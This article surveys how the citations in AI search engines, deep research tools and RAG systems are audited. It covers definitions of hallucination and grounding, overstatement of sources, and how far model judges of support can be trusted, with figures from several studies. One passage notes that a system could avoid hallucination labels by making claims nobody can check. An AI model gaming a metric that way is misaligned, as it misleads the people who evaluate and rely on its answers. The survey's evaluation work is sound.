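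- A grounded claim has support in the trace, even if it later proves false.
- A verified but ungrounded claim has no support in the trace, but outside evidence confirms it.
- An unverified claim has no support in the trace, and outside evidence doesn't settle it.
- A hallucinated claim has no support in the trace, and outside evidence contradicts it.

One hallucinated claim from Kimi K3 was that shares in the toymaker Pop Mart had risen 16.6% since the start of the year, but the data the model had retrieved implied a fall of about 17%.

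Zhou and colleagues argue that both conditions are necessary. If an auditor treated every ungrounded claim as a hallucination, 43% to 91% of the flagged claims would be false alarms, because outside evidence confirms them. This is a good reason not to call such claims hallucinations. But an audit of support should still flag a true figure that has no source in the trace, because a reader can't check it from the agent's evidence.

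The choice of definition can change the result for the same answer. These are the rates for the four claims about Parasite, given that Bong was in fact born in Daegu:

| What counts as a failure | Failing claims | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A claim without support in its own citations | The award and the birthplace | 50% of claims |
| A claim without support in any supplied passage | The birthplace | 25% of claims |
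| A claim that is unsupported and false | None | 0% of claims |
| An answer with at least one unsupported claim | The birthplace | 100% of answers |

If the system had written "Seoul" instead of "Daegu", the rate of unsupported and false claims would have risen to 25% and the other rates would have stayed the same.

Changing the definition can also reverse the ranking of two systems. GPT-6 Astra, running on OpenAI's Codex software, gave a hallucinated claim in 0.9% of its responses, though 14.78% of its claims were verified but ungrounded. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running on a program called Pi, gave a hallucinated claim in 41.7% of its responses, while 1.48% of its claims were verified but ungrounded. An investor worried about false figures would therefore prefer GPT-6 Astra, though an auditor tracing true figures to their sources would have fewer gaps to fill with DeepSeek.

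The rate of verified but ungrounded claims depended more on the surrounding software than on the model. In a comparison of three models on three programs, differences between programs explained 28.6% of the variation in this rate, and differences between models explained 8.8%. An agent has little evidence for its claims if it looks nothing up, and Claude Opus 5.5 made no recorded tool calls in 56.5% of its responses on Codex but only 5.7% on Pi.

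The stricter definition has two gaps. First, a system can avoid having its claims labeled as hallucinations by making claims that nobody can check, since these count as unverified. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report the combined rate of hallucinated and unverified claims. Second, a false claim doesn't count as a hallucination if the agent copied it from a faulty source, although it can still lower the agent's overall quality score.

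Xu and colleagues' data allow the same comparison on a much larger scale. If only direct contradictions count as failures, 2.7% of the claims in AI Overviews fail. Adding claims on which the cited pages conflict gives 4.1%, and adding claims the cited pages omit gives the published 11.0%. An auditor who also rejected vague support would report 15.4%. At least one unsupported claim appears in 58.1% of overviews. If unsupported claims were evenly spread at a rate of 11%, about 78% of overviews with 13 claims would contain at least one, so the failures seem to cluster in some overviews.

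### Google's AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Google showed an overview written by a custom Gemini model for 7,583 of them. They extracted 98,020 claims that they could check against at least one cited page, and used Grok 4.1 Fast as the judge. Annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they reviewed.

Most of the unsupported claims were omissions, but some of these may reflect gaps in the study's data. The researchers did not collect pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and other social platforms, which made up 14.2% of the citations. If those pages supported every omitted claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported rate would fall from 11.0% to about 6.7%. If they also supported every contradicted claim in those overviews, and these then counted as supported, the rate would be about 5.3%. This second figure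 is too low even as a best case, because the study classes a claim that one cited page supports and another contradicts as ambiguous, which counts as unsupported.

Timing caused other apparent failures. Only 48.2% of claims in the climate category had support, compared with 94.8% in health. The climate figure was low mainly because the searches were often for the weather, and the temperatures and forecasts had changed by the time the researchers collected the cited pages.

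The websites Google cited were more credible than those in its ordinary first-page results, but source quality was almost unrelated to whether the source supported the claim (correlation of about 0.045). Better sources alone are therefore unlikely to fix unsupported claims. About half of the searches were about sports, so the overall rate may not represent searches in general.

### Search engines and deep research products

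In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine public configurations of AI search products, with results as of August 27, 2025. Some were ordinary AI search engines, and others were deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. Of the questions, 168 were on debated topics, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

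The audit arranges each answer as two grids, with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source. One grid marks which sources the statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it. Two of the eight measures compare the grids:

citation accuracy = pairs marked in both grids / pairs marked in the citation grid

citation thoroughness = pairs marked in both grids / pairs marked in the support grid

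In an example from Venkit and colleagues, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, and there are ten pairs of a statement and a source that supports it. The answer's accuracy is therefore 4/7 and its thoroughness is 4/10. Three other measures concern the sources: how many are uncited, how many are needed to cover all the supported statements, and how many relevant statements no source supports. The last three assess whether the text is relevant, one-sided or overconfident.

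The results for six of the configurations varied widely:

| Product | Statements per answer | Relevant statements | Unsupported, among relevant statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 141.6 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 23.9 | 12.4% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 web search | 34.9 | 41.1% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| You.com deep research | 52.7 | 45.5% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
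| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 13.2% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 30.1 | 22.5% | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The exact percentages may be unreliable. For both versions of GPT-5, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, although there is no reason they should. That could be a coincidence or a calculation error. Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile. They imply about six citations per report, more than half of them accurate, but only one supported relevant statement in every six reports. Most of the accurate citations would have to belong to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The paper's text also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, ten points lower than the figure in its table.

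The method may inflate the unsupported rate. The judge, GPT-5 by default, compared each statement with one source at a time, so a conclusion that combines two sources could be marked unsupported even if both were correct and cited. Long research reports probably contain many such conclusions. The researchers also excluded the pages they could not read, about 15% of the links, so a statement supported only by one of those pages would count as unsupported.

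### Medical citations

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a cited medical source: whether it is real, whether it supports the particular claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's situation, given its date, study design and the patients it covered. Studies of support address only the second question.

The best-known study is *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, April 2025). It found that 50% to 90% of responses, depending on the model, were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one. Xu and colleagues repeat the 50% to 90% range as a share of statements rather than responses, which makes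 the older systems look much worse than Google's 11%. It is more accurate to compare GPT-4o's figure of nearly half with the 58.1% of AI Overviews that contain an unsupported claim, which puts GPT-4o slightly ahead.

Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026), in *VERICITE*, report still lower support. They had four language models answer 500 questions from BioASQ, a biomedical collection, using three or five abstracts from the medical database PubMed. An inference model found support for only 27% to 41% of the sentence-citation pairs. Support was lower with five abstracts than with three.

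Ma and colleagues also gave the models the documents that experts had selected for each question. The answers improved, but the citations did not improve substantially, which suggests that much of the problem lies in how models attach citations rather than in the search. Ma and colleagues call what they measure citation faithfulness, but their test measures whether the cited text supports the claim. If the inference model judged each citation separately, it could reject both citations for a correct claim that needs two abstracts to support it.

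### Comparing the rates

The headline figures come from different kinds of measurement:

| Study | Systems | Questions | What the judge compared | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Google AI Overviews | Trending searches | A claim with all the cited pages | 11.0% of claims |
| Venkit and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini, You.com, Copilot and Perplexity | Debates and expert questions | A statement with each listed source | 12.5% to 97.5% of relevant statements |
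| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o with web search, among others | Medical questions | A statement with its cited sources | About 30% of statements for GPT-4o |
| Ma and colleagues | Four language models | Biomedical questions | A sentence with a cited abstract | 59% to 73% of citation pairs |

Ranking the systems by these rates would be a mistake. A trending search about a film award often has a one-line answer that many pages state, while an expert's medical question may require a conclusion that no page states in full. A claim is also more likely to pass when it is checked against all the cited pages than against a single abstract. The studies used different judges, whose errors could explain some of the differences in the rates, and tested products that companies have since changed.

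Comparisons within a single study are safer, because every system gets the same questions, the same judge and the same method of splitting answers into claims. Even then, the rate of unsupported claims does not show how many a reader will meet. GPT-5 deep research and Google's AI Overviews have similar rates, at 12.5% and 11.0%, but an average overview contains about 1.4 unsupported claims, while a GPT-5 report, which is far longer, would contain about 15.

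## Whether the claim is stronger than its evidence

A passage can be about the right fact and still be too weak for the sentence that cites it. For example, a passage stating that a drug may help some patients doesn't justify writing that the drug will help patients. Claim force is how strong a claim is about causes, certainty, scope, time and numbers. A passage warrants a claim if it supports the claim as worded, at its full force. Ordinary support labels don't always capture this difference. Xu and colleagues, for instance, counted an overly specific claim about when the Oscars would end as supported.

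### Exaggeration in health news

The idea comes from research on health news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the papers they announced and with 668 news stories. Where a study had found only a correlation, they rated the main statements on a seven-step scale. The two lowest steps are for making no statement and for stating that there is no relation. The other five are for increasingly strong claims, for example that wine is "associated with" cancer, is "linked to" it, "might increase" the risk, "can increase" the risk, or increases the risk.

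By this measure, 33% of the press releases made a stronger causal claim than the paper. Sumner and colleagues also found that 40% gave more direct advice than the paper did, and that 36% of those about animals, cells or simulations drew stronger conclusions about humans. They compared each press release with its paper without assuming that the paper was right, and noted that many papers already exaggerate.

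News stories exaggerated a causal claim 81% of the time when the press release had done so, and 18% of the time when it had not. This is only a correlation. In a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, suggesting press release wording that better matched the evidence raised the share of headlines that fitted the evidence only from 52% to 56%. The true effect of better wording may be larger, because the analysis included press releases whose writers ignored the suggestions.

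Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, used the scale to test whether software can detect exaggeration. Each item pairs a sentence from a press release with one from the abstract of the paper it describes, and experts rated the causal strength of both. The press release is labelled as exaggerating the finding if its rating is higher, and as downplaying it if lower. Of 663 pairs, 144 were exaggerated, 113 were downplayed and the rest matched.

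In *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, Gershman and Ullman (2023) found that people who read that X is "associated with an increased risk of" Y tend to infer that X causes Y. An audit that rates claims on a scale of wording could therefore pass a carefully worded sentence that leaves readers with a causal belief.

### Five ways to exceed a passage

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, applied the same idea to cited answers and extended it from causal wording to five axes. These examples come from their benchmark, ForceBench:

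| Axis | What the passage warrants | Stronger claim citing the same passage |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Taking sodium valproate in pregnancy is associated with a risk of up to 40% of neurodevelopmental disorders in the child | Taking it results in that risk |
| Modality (certainty) | Men may have been more susceptible to the plague of 1361–1362 | Men were more susceptible |
| Scope | In a trial, one drug was not superior to another for children with prolonged seizures | The same finding, for patients with prolonged seizures |
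| Temporal validity | New Jersey had nine casinos as of 2019 | There are currently nine |
| Numeric precision | Ebola's R0, the average number of people each case infects, is typically around 1.5 to 2.0 | Ebola's R0 is 2.0 |

A claim is calibrated to its passage if

force of the claim ≤ force of the evidence, on every axis

A claim fails if it goes further than the passage on even one axis, whether or not it is true. Valproate may well cause the disorders, but a passage that reports only an association doesn't warrant saying so. Wang and colleagues call it citation laundering when a related source makes such a claim look justified.

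The condition rules out overstatement but not understatement. "Ebola's R0 is somewhere between 1 and 10" would pass, although it is much less precise than the passage. An auditor who cares about useful answers has to check for understatement separately.

Many claims cannot be ranked against each other by strength. Suppose a passage states that a drug may help children. The claims "the drug helps children" and "the drug may help patients of any age" are both too strong for the passage, but neither is stronger than the other, because the first is more certain and the second is broader in scope. Claims about different subjects also cannot be ranked. The ≤ sign therefore stands for a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked.

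Claims can be hard to rank by strength even along a single axis. For example, neither "between 1.5 and 2.0" nor "between 1.7 and 2.5" contains the other. Scope is especially hard to rank, because changing "all children" to "all patients" strengthens a claim, while changing "some children" to "some patients" weakens it. A narrower claim can also go beyond its evidence. *DeepFact* (2026), a study of errors in deep research reports, gives the example of applying a global trend to one region without evidence that the region follows it.

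One alternative is to score each claim directly against its evidence. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of machine-learning papers. Eight language models scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), using evidence from the rest of the paper and its reviewers' comments. The scores agreed fairly well with two human raters (0.62, where 1 is perfect), though the raters checked only 30 claims. A graded score can separate slight from serious exaggeration, which a yes-or-no label can't do. But using a single score requires deciding how to weigh excess certainty against excess scope, which the five-axis condition doesn't specify.

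### Building and scoring the ForceBench pairs

Wang and colleagues avoided most of these problems by comparing only claims that share a subject and differ mainly on one axis. A ForceBench item has one cited passage, a calibrated claim that the passage warrants, and a slightly stronger version that the passage doesn't warrant. A good judge should give the calibrated claim the higher score.

Wang and colleagues drew passages from existing collections of cited answers, choosing ones with a visible limit, such as a hedge, a date or a restricted population. Two research assistants reviewed each of 433 candidate items and decided whether it really made the passage's claim stronger. Before they reconciled their decisions, their agreement was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They accepted 283 items and rejected the rest, for example because the stronger claim was supported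 after all or introduced a new fact. Wang and colleagues then balanced the number of items across the axes and removed a few unsuitable ones, leaving 198 pairs for the main tests, about 40 per axis.

The agreement figure may be inflated. The assistants saw a draft of each item that already identified the calibrated claim, the stronger claim and the reason for the difference, so they were partly agreeing with the same suggestion. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter procedure for similar pairs, in which three annotators didn't know which sentence had been edited. For 246 of the 288 edits meant to make a claim stronger, a majority of annotators agreed that the edit did so, which means about one in seven failed.

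ForceBench uses two measures:

monotonicity violation rate = pairs in which the stronger claim scores as high or higher / all pairs

force sensitivity = average of (score of calibrated claim − score of stronger claim)

A tie counts as a violation because it gives no reason to prefer the warranted wording. When the judge answers a general question about support, "fully supported" is worth 1 point, "partially supported" 0.5, and every other label 0. An imaginary judge might score four of the pairs like this:

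| Pair | Calibrated claim | Stronger claim | Difference | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valproate | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Plague | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Seizures | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Casinos | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | Yes |

violation rate = 2/4 = 50%

force sensitivity = (1 + 0 + 0.5 − 0.5)/4 = 0.25

### What changes when the judge is asked about strength

Wang and colleagues tested Qwen 3.6 Flash, GLM 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 as judges. Each model saw one claim at a time, so it could not compare the two versions. With the general prompt, it had to judge whether the passage supported the claim. With a second prompt, it had to identify the strongest claim the passage warranted and judge whether the given claim exceeded it on any of the five axes. The table combines the four models' results and includes simpler methods for comparison.

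| Method | Violation rate | Force sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a citation is present | 100% | 0 |
| Overlap of names and other key terms | 36.4% | 0.066 |
| Overlap of words | 32.8% | 0.066 |
| Word overlap with penalties for dropped hedges, dates and ranges | 23.2% | 0.248 |
| Models asked about support in general | 47.2% | 0.333 |
| Models asked about strength, with the axes named | 24.5% | 0.754 |
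| Models asked about strength, without the axes | 24.5% | 0.753 |
| Models given irrelevant criteria | 50.9% | 0.480 |

When asked about support in general, the models failed to prefer the warranted wording in almost half the pairs, and did worse than a program that counts shared words. The program's better result doesn't show that counting words is a good way to judge evidence, because a calibrated claim often repeats the passage's own "may" or "around", which raises its word overlap, and the program's finely graded scores rarely tie.

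Asking about strength roughly halved the violation rate. The last two rows test whether the rate fell only because the prompt listed the axes on which Wang and colleagues had built the pairs. One control prompt asked whether the passage justified the claim exactly as worded, without listing any axes, and its violation rate was the same. The other told the judge to consider qualities such as writing clarity, citation placement and fluency. Although it used the same answer labels as the strength prompts, including one for a claim that goes beyond its evidence, the violation rate rose to 50.9%. The gain therefore seems to come from the instruction to judge strength, rather than from the list of axes or the labels.

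Wang and colleagues caution that the two main prompts ask different questions, so the drop from 47.2% to 24.5% doesn't show that the judges got better at a single task. A judge might reasonably call a claim supported if the passage backs its main point, and object to the wording only when asked about it. An auditor who wants to know whether the evidence warrants a claim should ask that explicitly.

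Force sensitivity is harder to compare across the prompts because their scores differ in scale. Under the general prompt, a judge that moves from "fully" to "partially supported" produces a difference of only 0.5. The other prompts have no halfway score, so every correctly ordered pair has a difference of 1. The prompt with irrelevant criteria therefore has a higher sensitivity than the general prompt, even though the judge orders fewer pairs correctly with it.

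*FACTWASH* (2026), a study of how AI systems rewrite information into stored memories, suggests why judges approve overstated claims. A person had marked 20 memories as likely to mislead a later reader, and a model judge given the same criterion missed 14 of them, explaining that the memory had captured the "core fact" or kept the key information. A judge that checks whether the main point survived will tend to approve a rewrite that turns hearsay into fact. The judge's explanations may not reveal what produced its verdicts, but they fit the ForceBench results. A larger model missed fewer of the misleading memories, but still missed some.

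ForceBench can't show how often citation checkers fail in practice, because Wang and colleagues chose passages that made overstatement easy to construct. Each pair is in English and uses a single passage, so the benchmark doesn't cover conclusions that combine several sources. Each judge ran only once with each prompt, so another run might give somewhat different rates.

### The overstatements that judges miss

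With the general prompt, the judges did best on the relation axis, where a change such as "associated with" to "causes" is obvious from the wording. They did worse on modality, time and numbers, where a judge has to notice a hedge, a date or a range. The word-overlap program with penalties was also weak on time and numbers, failing on 43.6% of the temporal pairs and 35.0% of the numeric ones, but only about 13% of the others. It handled modality well when the hedge was an explicit word it could look for.

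Chen, Chen and colleagues used seven judges to measure a related difference, between edits that widen what a claim covers (scope) and edits that make it more committed (strength). Given the claim "the method may improve performance in this basin", a scope edit could extend it to all basins, and a strength edit could remove the "may". The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers chose cut-offs at which harmless edits rarely changed a verdict. The table shows how often each kind of edit changed a verdict.

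| Edit | Type | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring subject | Scope | 44.5% |
| Strengthen a quantifier | Scope | 44.5% |
| Remove the conditions under which an effect appeared | Strength | 37.9% |
| Restate one observation as a standing fact | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier | Strength | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Strength | 21.0% |
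| Change only format, style or word order | Harmless | 2.9% to 8.4% |

On average, scope edits changed the verdict about 12 percentage points more often than strength edits. The division between the two types is debatable, since removing the conditions on a result, counted here as a strength edit, also widens the range of cases it covers. Counting it as a scope edit would increase the gap to about 16 points. Of the real changes, removing a hedge changed the verdict least often, only about one time in five. This is the most practical result, because removing a hedge is one of the simplest ways to overstate a source.

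### How often models strengthen what they read

Studies of rewriting and summarizing give some idea of how often models state claims more strongly than their sources do. These studies don't test complete retrieval systems, but a model in such a system also has to restate what it reads.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase single-sentence scientific findings. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. When the models rewrote the findings as news, the share reached 75.3%. Most models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but the larger GPT-5.4 mostly lowered it. It changed the certainty in 46.1% of its news versions and raised it in only 15.1%.

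These percentages are rough because people often disagree about which of two sentences is more certain. Agreement among the human raters was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The main results use verdicts from GPT-5.4 mini, which matched the raters' average view better than a typical rater did.

With instructions to keep the meaning and avoid unsupported content already in place, adding an explicit instruction to preserve certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. But around 40% of the rewrites still changed the certainty. An audit that reported only the average change would show almost no problem, even though many individual claims were too strong.

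Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts to see whether the summaries broadened the scope of the findings. They looked for three changes: dropping a quantity, so that a finding about some patients becomes one about patients in general; moving a result from the past tense to the present; and turning a finding into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these broad conclusions, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts. Claude models generalized much less. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether the broader conclusions went beyond the text, not whether other evidence justified them.

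When the prompt told ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies, the number of summaries with broad conclusions rose from 65 to 80. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that asking for accuracy pushes a model to sound certain, so it makes claims that are narrower in scope but more strongly worded. That explanation doesn't fit Peters and Chin-Yee's results well, because dropping quantities and changing tense both widen a claim's scope by Chen, Chen and colleagues' own definition.

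Newer models still overstate their sources. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) took 40 questions from newly accepted research papers and asked current OpenAI and Anthropic models whether anyone had already studied them. In one answer, GPT-6 Sol cited a study of privacy decisions as covering most of a proposed project, but that study had tested different settings and used much more information about each user. Across all the models, 43 claims said that a cited paper answered the question or fell short by only one major difference, and 34 of those claims were wrong.

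The models could usually detect the error when they checked the paper separately, rejecting 31 of those 34 claims. In a larger test on questions adapted from published papers, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones, so they weren't simply rejecting everything. Checking each claim against its source after writing therefore looks more promising than telling the model in advance to be accurate.

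## How far a judge's verdict on support can be trusted

Checking a claim against its source works only if the judge can tell whether the source supports it. An auditor therefore needs to know how often the judge accepts unsupported claims and how often it rejects supported ones.

### Kinds of judge

Human judges usually set the standard for the others. Researchers validate them by having two people label the same items independently and measuring how often they agree. Some of that agreement is luck, so many studies report Cohen's kappa:

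kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee, 2026) had two annotators sort 107 passages into three grades of evidence. They agreed on 93.5% of the passages, but kappa was only 0.66 because one grade was so common that they would have agreed about 81% of the time by chance. Neither figure shows that the annotators were right, since both could have made the same mistake.

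ALCE and many other audits use entailment models, also called natural language inference models. Newer small checkers such as MiniCheck are trained on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims. Researchers validate these models on public collections of labelled claims, such as the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. A single accuracy figure can hide the fact that a judge accepts almost every claim, so *GauntletScore* (2026), a checker tested on that leaderboard, also reports its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims separately.

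General language models can judge support without special training, but their verdicts depend on the prompt, as their failures on overstated claims show. The most direct way to validate such a judge is to have people label a sample of claims from the same audit. Better instructions can improve a judge's agreement with people. In *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about audio, a rubric for each question improved agreement more than any other change.

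### How a judge's errors change the measured rate

Suppose a judge accepts 20% of unsupported claims (its false-accept rate) and rejects 5% of supported ones (its false-reject rate). It checks 1,000 claims from each of two systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that really have support | 900 | 600 |
| Supported claims the judge accepts | 855 | 570 |
| Unsupported claims the judge accepts | 20 | 80 |
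| Measured support rate | 87.5% | 65.0% |

measured rate = true rate × (1 − false-reject rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-accept rate

The judge underrates the better system and overrates the worse one, so the measured gap between them is 22.5 percentage points instead of 30. For a system with a true rate of 80%, the two kinds of error would cancel out and the measured rate would be correct, even though the judge would be wrong about 80 of the 1,000 claims.

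Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

true rate = (measured rate − false-accept rate) / (1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate)

System A: (0.875 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) = 0.90

The correction assumes that the error rates are accurate and apply to the system being audited. It also makes any sampling error in the measured rate a third larger, because it divides that rate by 0.75.

Correcting the overall rate doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. The judge rejects 125 of System A's claims, and 45 of those (36%) have support. For System B, the share is 9%. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in papers written by AI agents, measures this share to show how often a negative verdict would be a "false accusation".

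The choice of claims for the human check matters too. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), an annotator found 46 unsupported claims in a sample of 101, and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had missed none of them. But the sample contained about equal numbers of claims that Gemini had accepted and rejected. Even with no mistakes among the roughly 50 accepted claims, the true error rate for accepted claims could be as high as 6%. If the judge accepts most of a system's claims, it could therefore miss many errors.

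### How often people and models agree

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares human and model judgments of answers submitted to the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search systems. The answers came from 45 submissions and covered 36 topics. Trained assessors and GPT-4o each judged whether the first passage cited for a sentence gave it full, partial or no support.

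On 22 topics, the assessors judged support without seeing GPT-4o's labels and matched it on 56% of 6,742 judgments. Based on the published counts, chance alone would produce about 34% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.33. On the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, and agreement rose to 72%. Seeing the label may have influenced them, so the higher agreement doesn't show that their judgments were better.

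GPT-4o found support more often than the assessors did. Working from scratch, the assessors found no support in 35% of cases, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. If partial support counts as half, the average support rate was 53% according to the assessors and 64% according to GPT-4o.

The two nevertheless ranked the submissions similarly. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order, was above 0.79, so they agreed on roughly nine pairs in ten. A judge that is too generous to every system can still rank them well, so GPT-4o was a better substitute for people for ranking systems than for measuring their support rates. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, found the same pattern with the open model GPT-OSS 120B. It ranked systems much as the assessors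 did, but scores on individual questions varied more.

The assessors were not always right. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 cases in which an assessor and GPT-4o disagreed. In the cases that assessors had judged from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time. In one case, a sentence stated that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The passage gave those ages, but the assessor marked the sentence as unsupported. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence or confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists.

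This check relied on one person and covered only disputed cases, so it can't show that GPT-4o was more accurate overall. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o much more than the independent person did. Both models labelled about half of the disputed cases as partial support. Models may share labelling tendencies, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is correct.

Models also have trouble noticing missing support on newer benchmarks. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested models on 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court. The best were up to 97% accurate, but models still accepted some unsupported claims even when they had the full text of the decision. Missing support was harder to detect than a direct contradiction. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, found that models did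 worse when they had to locate the relevant content in longer sources or across several sources. A judge's accuracy on short passages may therefore overstate how well it will do on whole web pages.

Some judges are more lenient than others. Of the three judges in the multimodal search study, Grok 4.1 Fast agreed least with the annotators. It missed 14 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 6 supported ones in one sample, and missed 7 and wrongly flagged 3 in the other. Xu and colleagues used the same model to judge Google's AI Overviews, so the rate of unsupported claims they report may be somewhat low, although their own annotators almost always agreed with its verdicts.

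### Judges that accept claims without evidence

In *GroundedGEO*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied AI search engines that rank products, where a seller might invent claims to rank higher. They gave three model judges a set of records for each product search, including listings, buyer reviews and certification registry entries, and asked them whether any record backed a given claim.

Two people labelled 370 claims, agreeing with a kappa of 0.83, and a further review settled their disagreements. In the final labels, 166 claims had no backing and 204 (55.1%) had some, though for 91 of those the only backing was the seller's own statement. The last column of the table shows the share of claims that each judge did not mark as unsupported, which can be compared with the 55.1%.

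| Judge | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Share not marked unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | 72.9% | 1.0% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 45.2% | 3.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.1% | 3.9% | 61.1% |

DeepSeek-Flash's false-accept rate includes claims on which it abstained, and is 55.4% without them. The correction formula recovers the true figure of 55% from DeepSeek's 87.3%, but it divides by only 0.26, which makes any sampling error almost four times larger. With a judge this lenient, an auditor might do better to use the human labels directly.

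All three judges failed the reliability test that Xia and colleagues had set in advance. The test required an average score of 0.75 across the labels, which was probably too hard, since even the labels assigned when the researchers built the benchmark scored only 0.69 against the human ones. But the test also required a kappa of 0.60, and the best judge reached 0.44, compared with 0.86 for the benchmark's labels.

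Xia and colleagues note that the errors are consistent with judges accepting claims that sound plausible without properly checking the records, but warn that the totals don't establish this. A judge might instead have read the records and mistaken a related one for proof. Giving the judges the same claims without the records would help distinguish these explanations, because a judge that relies on plausibility would probably accept about as many claims as it did with them.

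Even a perfect judge will reject true claims if their evidence is missing. To test this, Xia and colleagues ranked products with unsupported claims lower, then removed the records that backed honest descriptions. The share of those descriptions ranked in the top three fell from 75.3% to 44.7%, although their text had not changed.

### A comparison that reversed when the judge saw the full text

Missing evidence led to a false result in Cochran's (2026) *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, which compared two systems on 13 questions about 24 research papers. One was a RAG system that searched once per question, and the other browsed a wiki that Claude Opus 4.7 had written from the papers in advance. The same model wrote both systems' answers, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them without being told which system had produced each one.

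Cochran registered three predictions in May 2026, before any scoring but 77 minutes after the wiki system had started answering. The first was that the wiki would be better than RAG at combining papers. On a ten-point scale, it scored 6.6 points higher for connecting findings, but its 1.6-point lead for organization missed the registered threshold of 2, so Cochran called this prediction weakly supported. The second was that RAG would do at least as well as the wiki on groundedness, meaning how well claims trace back to sources, for single-fact questions. The judges' average scores supported this, but Gemini's scores alone would have refuted it. The third was that the wiki would take more resources to build but fewer to use. Instead, it used about 21 times as many tokens per question as RAG.

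The judges' agreement depended on what they were scoring. The correlation between their rankings was 0.81 for connecting papers, which the instructions defined as combining at least two papers, but only 0.04 for groundedness. GPT-5.4 gave RAG a higher average groundedness score than the wiki, while Gemini scored the wiki higher, so the choice of judge could decide which system won.

In a later analysis outside the registered plan, GPT-5.4 checked individual claims against the text they cited. The paper's first version reported that 40.2% of the wiki's cited claims had support, compared with 18.9% of RAG's, and suggested that writing the wiki had put the evidence into a form that matched the claims. But the scoring program had kept only the first 1,500 characters of each cited passage. RAG's passages were about 2,500 characters long and the wiki's were about 430, so the cut affected 128 of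 RAG's 132 cited claims and none of the wiki's 241.

| Judgment | RAG supported | Wiki supported | RAG unsupported | Wiki unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, shortened passages | 18.9% | 40.2% | 34.1% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.4, full passages | 53.8% | 41.5% | 12.1% | 7.1% |
| First annotator, 100 claims | 78% | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| Second annotator, 100 claims | 78% | 86% | 16% | 10% |

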